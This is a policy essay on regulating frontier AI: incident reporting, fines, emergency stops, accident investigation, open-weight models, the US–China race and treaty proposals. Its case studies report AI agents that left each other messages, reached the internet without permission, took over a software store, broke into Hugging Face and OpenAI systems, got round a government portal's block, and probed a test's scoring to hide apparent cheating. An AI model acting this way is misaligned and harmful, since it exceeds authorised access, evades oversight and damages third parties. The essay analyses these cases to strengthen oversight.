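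The pause ended in stages. In February 1980, the NRC let the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee load fuel and run tests at low power. That August, it gave North Anna 2, in Virginia, the first full-power licence since the accident. By then it had an action plan listing the changes plants needed to make, including better operator training and clearer control rooms. In December 1979, President Carter had urged the NRC to finish its work within six months. His deadline was not binding, but it made an open-ended pause harder to defend.

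The NRC treated operating reactors differently. It let most of them keep running, but those from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's had to shut down temporarily and make changes. This resembles the "similar models" rule in coordinated pausing, but it was easier to apply because everyone knew who had built each reactor.

Companies with permits could also keep building. The owners of finished plants suffered most, because they were paying interest on reactors they could not use. Stopping operation but not construction made sense for reactors, because a reactor without fuel can't melt down. The equivalent for AI would be to stop releases and let training continue, which would not address the risks inside the company.

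Nuclear utilities had less reason than AI developers to resist regulation. Most had a local monopoly, so they did not lose customers to a rival if a plant opened a year late. They also could not have run a reactor in secret, whereas an AI developer could keep training in a data centre it had not reported to the regulator.

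## Enforcing the rules and learning from incidents

A regulator would have a fair chance of finding a developer's unreported data centre. Training a model just above the EU's threshold in eight weeks takes about 10,000 chips. Those chips draw roughly 14 megawatts, enough for more than 10,000 American homes, so the electricity company would know about them. A hidden training run in a known data centre is harder to find, because 10,000 chips might be only 2% of a company's stock. The law could require cloud companies to record who ran each large job and for how long.

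Computing records can't show what a model did, though. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a planned test, so the records would have looked normal. Inspectors can read only a sample of the agents' logs. Incident reports require the least work from the regulator, but they depend on the developer to notice an incident and admit that it was serious.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company knew and chose not to report. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who disclose catastrophic risks, and lets them sue. But it protects only employees whose job involves managing such risks, and legislators dropped contractors from the bill, according to a State Assembly analysis. Anthropic would protect contractors too, and would ban contract terms that stop people from going to the authorities. Even then, employees may own shares worth millions in the company they would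 be reporting. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects in large cases, but 30% of the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 would be only $300,000.

Outside researchers can compare a company's conduct with its published promises. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore California law, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. Researchers can rarely do this for unreleased models. Victims sometimes notice what those models do, as Hugging Face did, but the Australian government did not know that an OpenAI agent had entered one of its websites.

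### The attack on Hugging Face

According to its own technical report, OpenAI had three warnings before the attack. In late May, a team inside the company saw agents leaving each other messages in a shared software store and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff on call traced it to a test of hacking ability and let the test continue. On 5 July, after the store crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. Staff shut the store down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about. But the managers responsible for incidents did not realise how important the agents' messages were, and OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

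The agents got out again the next day. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, after another alarm, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and concluded that the agents were probably responsible. It told the public a day later. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

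OpenAI then invited the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May warning and the later break-in at OpenAI. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned repairs. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR said that the report disclosed any other important removals.

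OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but expected the scorer to check their logs and fail them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

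METR needed more data than OpenAI first gave it. On its first two visits, it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, it received nearly 1,200 transcripts from agents that had used the message board. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the investigator Ajeya Cotra says the team learned only on its last day there how the agents had organised themselves. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thinks the break-in at OpenAI was probably more important than the part his colleagues could study.

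A regulator with the right powers would have had several chances to act sooner. If developers had to report within 72 hours whenever a model got past their controls, the first report would have arrived around the end of May, six weeks before the attack. The report on the 5 July discovery would have been due on 8 July, and the regulator could have stopped the tests until someone outside the company had checked the repairs. But the staff on call had not thought the June alarm serious, so the company would not have known to report it. The regulator would also need direct access to the alarm log. Its staff might still have missed the significance of what they saw, as nuclear inspectors did at Davis-Besse.

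The regulator could also have asked every developer on 16 July whether its agents had attacked Hugging Face. That would have been too late to help Hugging Face, but OpenAI's agents were still at large in the company's own systems three days later.

### The Australian Medicare portal

The second case did much less damage, but the victim waited far longer to hear about it. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. When a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the block. It saw aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no sign that it had read patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

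OpenAI discovered the breach while searching billions of past runs for misbehaviour after the Hugging Face attack. Documents tabled in parliament, and set out in order in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed the agency that runs Medicare, using an address for tips from the public. Agency staff opened the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent, and the public learned of it on 24 September.

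OpenAI said it had spent the weeks after the discovery "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That explains why a full report took time, but not why OpenAI waited four weeks to send a short warning. The Australian government's own systems had missed the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

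With a duty to warn victims within 72 hours, the news would have come by 15 August. To learn of the breach before August, a regulator would have needed the power to make developers search their old logs and a reason to use it, and the May warning at OpenAI would have been a good one. The warning to Canberra sat unread in a public inbox for a day and a half, and a regulator with a desk staffed around the clock could have passed it to the right people there.

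### What developers must report, and how fast

Neither case clearly had to be reported under American state law. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain that California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California's emergency office said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

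European law has a different gap. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on sale, so OpenAI might have had to report that model's part.

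| Rule or proposal | Deadline | What starts the clock | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Discovery of the incident | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Learning of a serious incident | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
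| Anthropic's framework | 15 days | Discovery, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Not specified; rises with worldwide revenue and repeat violations |

When New York's reporting clock starts matters at least as much as its shorter deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) notes that California requires a report only once an incident has definitely taken place, so a developer there can delay reporting by continuing to investigate. The EU's voluntary code of practice defines "undue delay" with specific deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

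A very short deadline for reporting an incident produces thin reports and takes engineers away from fixing the problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a simple notice first and the details once the incident is over. EU cybersecurity law already takes this approach for many essential services, requiring a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. An AI regulator could use the same deadlines.

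Changing the definition of a reportable incident would help more than changing the deadline. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as hacking, or show that security failed, even if nobody was hurt, and would let an agency revise the list as it learns. OpenAI now wants California to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and testing, but it defines such incidents as conduct that could compromise another organisation's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The law should also cover a model that defeats only its developer's own controls, because OpenAI missed a warning of that kind.

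### Would the fines deter anyone?

New York's maximum fines, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, are too small to deter a large developer. At its August revenue rate of $65 billion a year, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes and $3 million in about 24. Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act* reported that an earlier version of the law allowed fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, but even $30 million is only about four hours of Anthropic's revenue.

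Suppose that reporting an incident would delay a launch by a week, at a cost of $50 million. A company that cared only about money would hide the incident even if it were certain to pay the $1 million penalty. Under the European formula, the maximum penalty for a company of Anthropic's size would be $1.95 billion, so hiding the incident would lose money on average once the chance of paying that much exceeded about 2.6%. Bad publicity and lawsuits also deter companies, but mostly when the companies expect to be found out.

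Fines linked to revenue have two weaknesses. A developer with no products has no revenue, so the law also needs a high fixed minimum fine or the option of basing fines on spending. Very large fines may also lead employees to stop writing down problems that could cost the company billions. The regulator should impose small fines for reports that are a few days late and reserve the largest fines for concealment and repeated violations.

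Penalties for individuals may deter more than penalties for companies. Anthropic proposes that each developer name the officer responsible for its safety framework and certify every year that it has followed the framework, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. Under American law, an executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report can go to prison. A similar rule for AI should apply only to deliberate lies, since an officer who feared prison for an honest mistake would seek months of legal advice before certifying anything.

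### From a correction notice to an emergency stop

| Sanction | When it fits | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Correction notice | A late report, or a weak control that has done no harm | A deadline, and a chance to correct the facts before publication |
| Fine | A false statement, or a notice that the developer ignored | A published scale and an appeal to a court |
| Halt on further releases | A serious fault that the developer has not repaired | A written list of the repairs that will end the halt, and fast review by a judge |
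| Limits on a model in use, or its withdrawal | Evidence that this particular model is dangerous | The same treatment for equally capable models, and time for essential users to switch |
| Emergency stop of training, testing or internal use | Agents out of control, or an imminent catastrophe | Expiry within days unless a court upholds it, and preservation of the evidence |

The regulator should normally start with the mildest sanction that would solve the problem, but it must be able to go straight to a stronger one. A fine would have been useless on 5 July, when OpenAI needed to keep its tests switched off. A halt on releases would not have helped either, because OpenAI never intended to release the most dangerous model.

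Withdrawing a model harms people who have done nothing wrong. A hospital that relies on the model may need weeks to replace it, so the regulator could first block the dangerous uses and allow the rest. The regulator can't withdraw an open-weight model and can only order the developer to stop distributing it.

An emergency stop can also destroy the evidence needed to explain what happened. OpenAI sensibly deactivated and encrypted the model that led the July attack, but METR then couldn't run it to test its theories. A stop order should require the developer to keep a sealed copy that investigators can run in isolation. Members of Congress have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act to create a way to shut down dangerous models, but a legal power to do so is of little use if nobody knows which systems to turn off, so developers should also rehearse the stop.

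### Should someone else investigate accidents?

In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration makes and enforces the rules. The NTSB has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. It can demand evidence, and it decides how far back to look. It lets airlines and manufacturers help collect the facts because they know the aircraft best, but it excludes them from the analysis. It can't fine anyone or change a rule, but it can make recommendations, and the department must reply to them within 90 days. Courts may not use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

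The best reason to copy this is that the regulator may be partly to blame. After the panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines 737 MAX, the NTSB faulted the FAA's oversight as well as Boeing. An AI regulator that had approved a model or ignored a warning would find it hard to fault itself in the same way. An investigator with legal powers would also not have had to accept OpenAI's dates. METR admitted that it had considered how its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had influenced its judgement calls in drafting, though it stood by its conclusions.

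The main objections to a second body that investigates incidents are that it would compete with the regulator for the same few experts and that it would be too slow. The NTSB often takes one to two years to finish a major investigation, and by then an AI developer would have replaced the model several times. The body would also have to choose among many incidents. METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions by May, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. And a body independent of the regulator would not necessarily be independent of the president, who dismissed a member of the NTSB in 2025.

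A small board would still be worth having. It could investigate three or four incidents a year, borrow testers from evaluators with no ties to the company involved, and publish its first findings within 30 days, as the NTSB usually does. The regulator could handle the other incidents, as long as it had to send the board every incident report it received.

### Confidential reports of near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning TWA's.

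The FAA set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has run it since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send in about 100,000 reports a year. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. In return for a report made within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for crimes or accidents.

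Under a similar system, the OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in May could have reported it without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Other developers could then have checked their own test systems, including Anthropic and Meta, which had similar incidents.

Anonymity would be much harder to protect in AI. There are only about five frontier developers, compared with dozens of airlines, so leaving out a company's name would hide much less, and colleagues might recognise the incident at once. The body receiving the reports could combine several before publishing, or wait a few months, but it would have to issue urgent warnings immediately. AI engineers also have no licence to lose, so the promise that attracts pilots would mean little to them. Their employers have more to fear from a report and would also want some protection.

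The regulator could offer not to fine a developer for a near miss that the developer reported within ten days, as long as nobody was harmed and the developer fixed the problem. The offer should not cover false statements or a second failure of the same kind. The regulator should still be able to order repairs, because otherwise a company could continue a dangerous test just by reporting it.

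## Dealing with developers and regulators in other countries

A promise not to fine a developer matters only if the regulator could otherwise fine it. A foreign developer may have no staff, offices or bank accounts in the country, and its home government may forbid it to admit inspectors. The regulator then has to use as leverage whatever the developer needs from the country, usually customers, computing power or chips.

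### Customers, hosts and chips

The simplest way to regulate foreign developers is to put conditions on access to the market. Demis Hassabis would make foreign models pass the same tests as American ones. The EU's AI Act already makes most foreign providers of general-purpose models appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the model's documents and deals with the AI Office. Providers accept such rules because they want customers there. A developer that earns nothing in a country can ignore its rules, and a small country that demands too much may not get the model.

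A regulator can also put duties on the companies that distribute foreign models. American cloud companies run Chinese models on their own servers, and Hugging Face offers their weights for download. The law could bar both from offering a new frontier model until the regulator had tested it. If the weights are public, the regulator can test the model without the developer's help, although it can't see the training records or interview the staff.

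Export controls limit what a foreign developer can build. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy with a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department also restricted China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote that rule. An AI regulator would therefore have to persuade several departments before it could use chips as leverage.

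Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also proposes using chips as a reward. Countries could import the best ones only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. Many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The reward is less attractive to China, which has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own chips. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thinks China's chips are "probably many years behind".

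### Why open-weight models escape

The best open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its weights are public, so no regulator can withdraw it, and anyone can republish an altered copy under another name.

The model's size gives regulators a little influence. It has about three trillion parameters and needs very powerful hardware to run, according to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. If each parameter takes half a byte, the weights alone fill 1.5 terabytes, which requires 11 H200 chips to hold in memory. So most users will rent access from a hosting company, which a regulator can control if the company is in the regulator's own country. But a criminal can rent from a host elsewhere or use a smaller model.

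A ban on hosting would therefore fall mainly on law-abiding users. It makes sense if testers find a fault that endangers those users, such as a hidden instruction to leak their data. It helps much less if the problem is the model's skill at hacking, because attackers abroad would still have the model, while users such as hospitals would lose an inexpensive tool.

For dangers like hacking, the regulator can do more by warning defenders early. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match closed models' scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177. So if testers find a dangerous ability in a new American model, defenders may have about three months before anyone can download something similar. The gap for a particular ability could be longer or shorter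 than the gap in overall scores.

### Would pacing hand the lead to China?

The most common objection to a national slowdown is that China would not join it. On this view, the United States would lose its lead, and the most dangerous models would then come from companies that American inspectors cannot visit.

Estimates of that lead vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Raschka compares only models that the public can use, and companies in both countries may have better ones they haven't released. The AI Futures Project puts the gap in capability at four to eight months. At the September summit, Trump claimed a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

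The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and use training methods that Americans discovered. The group estimates that if American progress stopped, Chinese developers would take about a year to catch up because they would have less to copy or steal.

A simple formula shows how much depends on this:

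time to catch up = lead ÷ (Chinese pace − American pace)

Suppose the lead equals six months of progress at today's American pace, which counts as 1.

| Chinese pace | If the United States halts | If it slows to half its pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 0.75 | 8 months | 24 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | Never |

The AI Futures estimate fits the bottom row, in which Chinese progress halves without new American models to learn from. But Chinese developers would have more to copy if American developers slowed to half speed than if they stopped, so "never" is too optimistic.

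Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they rely on copying other companies' models. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so many of the accounts could have passed for ordinary customers. If the accusation is right, copying is common, but these counts don't measure how much it improved the models.

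Some forms of pacing would also leave plenty to copy. During the AI Futures Project's temporary halt, companies would still serve customers, some of whom could be training their own models on the outputs. Once those customers had matched an old model, though, they could learn little from it and would have to make progress by themselves.

The group also argues that American companies can't yet keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, so racing ahead could let China steal the same models almost immediately. A country that slowed down and used the time to improve security might end up with a larger real lead. This is persuasive as long as companies do the security work, since otherwise they lose the time and their models remain just as easy to steal.

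The group adds that the United States could speed up again if China came close, but officials would have to notice in time, and a Chinese company could hide its best model. Restarting a stopped training programme may also take weeks. A slowdown of a few months therefore seems an acceptable risk, but one lasting years would need China's agreement.

Bessent has a different objection. He blames Chinese models for AI-based attacks and says the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. This is a good reason to keep supplying existing models to defenders during a slowdown, but it justifies training stronger ones only if the existing models aren't good enough for defence.

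### How Beijing and Chinese developers responded

China's government has rejected American calls to slow down. After Dario Amodei made such a call in a September essay, a Foreign Ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". It was easy to read that way because Amodei also asked Washington to keep its limits on selling advanced chips to China. The Commerce Ministry dismissed American complaints about distillation as groundless and said many AI companies use the technique.

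But Chinese officials share some of Amodei's worries. In a safety framework published on 14 September, an official standards body described a tendency toward recursive self-improvement and warned that the speed and direction of AI's development may go beyond what humans can foresee and control, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. An editorial in the state-owned *China Daily* that day called the proposed slowdown self-serving, but said the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

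Developers have shown even less interest in slowing down. Chinese companies released 16 models in one month around the time of Amodei's appeal. A DeepSeek engineer rejected pacing because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. DeepSeek has a commercial reason to agree with him, since it built its following on open-weight models. In December, Chinese AI experts were still arguing that innovation should continue alongside safety measures (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*).

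It is unclear from these statements whether China objects to pacing itself or to pacing combined with chip controls. The United States could find out by offering to bind its own companies first and to discuss the chip controls if China then bound its companies too.

### A model of a race between two countries

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to ask whether pausing can ever be in a country's own interest. Most work at KU Leuven, a Belgian university. Two are also at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at almost everything).

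In the model, two states are trying to build superintelligence. Each chooses to race, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause, which makes it slower but completely safe. Four parameters decide what they do:

- **The capability gap (Δ)** is how far the leader is ahead of the laggard.
- **The winner's advantage (W)** runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W.
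- **The cost of catastrophe (C)** is how bad losing control would be for both states, compared with the value of a safe win.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ)** is how unsure the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence, or whether anyone can.

If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A state that races while the other pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability. Depending on the parameters, the states end up in one of four situations. In "Safe Harmony" both pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" each pauses if it expects the other to and races otherwise. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races.

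The paper's formulas give the following ranges for C when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1):

| Capability gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A larger gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. With a gap of 0.2, the leader will pause alone once a catastrophe would be 1.4 times as bad as winning would be good, but the laggard won't join until it would be 3.6 times as bad. More uncertainty makes both more willing to pause. If σ doubles to 0.2, two equal rivals will both pause once C passes about 2.2, instead of 8.9.

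Slowing down first is therefore much safer for a leader that is well ahead. With a gap of 0.2, pausing while the laggard races cuts the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 62% and the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%. With a gap of 0.1, the leader's chance of winning falls from 73% to 38%, a drop few governments would accept. In the Trust situation, a leader that can prove it has slowed gives its rival a reason to slow too. Inspections could provide that proof and so change the outcome without changing what either country wants.

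*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players of a repeated race game were also tempted to neglect safety when they fell behind. Two players who always chose safety could expect 59 points each, compared with 68 each for two who never did and avoided disaster. Choosing safety therefore gave both players a higher expected score only when the chance of disaster was above about 13%.

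The Leuven model has important limits. Nobody can convert a lead of three or six months into a value of Δ. In the model, the states choose only once, so a leader can't speed up again if its rival gets close. A state that "pauses" can still win, so the pause is more like careful development than a real halt. The model also ignores copying, so if the laggard depends on the leader's AI models, slowing down first is safer than the model implies.

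### Accepting each other's tests

Regulators that agree on the need for tests could start by accepting each other's results. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, do this for aircraft under an agreement in force since 2011. When one has certified a design, the other accepts routine parts of the work and looks closely only at what is new or unusual.

Regulators can lose this trust within days, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX. After the second crash in March 2019, EASA grounded the plane a day before the FAA did. It then reviewed the changes to the plane, flew its own tests, and cleared it in January 2021, about two months after the FAA. An agreement on AI should similarly let each regulator repeat any test and suspend its acceptance of the other's results.

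Each side would need to verify that the other tests competently and that the tested model is the one on sale. Allies could do this by repeating a sample of each other's tests and comparing digital fingerprints of the weights. Classified tests for biological weapons would be harder to share. Governments may also not want to share early access to models, as suggested by reports that the White House asked for new American models to be kept from the British institute.

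The EU has so far offered to share methods with other countries, but not to accept their results. Its AI Office belongs to an international network of AI safety institutes, whose members include the United States, Britain and Japan. The network has run joint tests to see whether different teams get the same answers. Under the AI Act, assessment bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU can check high-risk AI products, such as some medical devices, but the Act has no similar provision for frontier models.

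### An international inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. It sets a threshold for each material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and tries to detect the loss of that much before anyone could turn it into a bomb.

An AI agency could count chips in the same way. Suppose inspectors visit every 30 days and want to rule out a secret training run of 10^26 FLOP between visits. That run would take about 78,000 H100 chips working at half their peak speed, so the inspectors could overlook a few thousand missing chips. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, about 780 chips would be enough, so the inspectors would have to account for every group of that size. Those chips would draw only about one megawatt, which would be easy to hide in a factory's electricity use.

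Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. This method shows the auditor whether a chip is in use, but not whether it is training a model or serving customers. The AI Futures Project suggests hardware such as taps on the network between machines, but thinks countries need to develop it quickly. If an agreement came before the hardware was ready, countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips.

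Undeclared sites are the other difficulty. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while IAEA inspectors visited its declared sites. After the programme was discovered in 1991, the agency gained wider powers, but only in countries that accept them.

The IAEA is also a poor precedent for the countries that matter most in AI. The treaty behind its inspections recognises the United States and China as nuclear powers, and they admit inspectors only to civilian sites they choose. A better precedent is the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. Under it, American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory for 13 years, while their counterparts monitored one in Utah.

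Belfield's agency would monitor compliance, promote AI research and share its benefits, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. Having one agency both promote and monitor AI repeats the conflict of interest that helped end the US Atomic Energy Commission. But an agency that offered only inspections would struggle to persuade countries to join.

### A treaty to stop development

The most ambitious proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using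 existing models. The limits might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems.

These limits are very strict. The example model from the earlier training compute calculation, at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would use 24 times the limit of 10^24. Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility (16 of them cost about $500,000 in total in 2025). At half speed, 16 chips would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP but four years to reach 10^24, so smaller groups of chips could not do much in secret.

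Better algorithms would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years and need no approval. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable, and inspectors would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

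This part of the treaty is the hardest to verify. A small state-backed team could develop new methods on ordinary computers, without the power supply that a large data centre needs. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons is a discouraging precedent. It did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing.

Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up the American lead and that governments could abuse its monitoring powers, but they argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom. They estimate that a US pause alone would gain about six months, and that a pause with China would gain perhaps a couple of years unless other countries joined. The AI Futures Project adds that a long agreement could leave a lot of computing power unused. If the agreement collapsed, companies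 could use all of it at once, and AI might advance faster than if they had never paused.

### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

Official talks are far from any of this. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Trump also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be a modest first step toward comparable tests and wouldn't require either country to show the other its models.

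Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American chip restrictions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that they announced no major breakthrough, although China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Xi had told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said that both wanted "moderate regulations" and had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but didn't say what these were. Nobody announced a limit on releases or on the pace of development.

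Trump and Xi are expected to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami. They could settle the practical details of the incident channel there, such as which incidents to report and how quickly, without resolving the dispute over chips.
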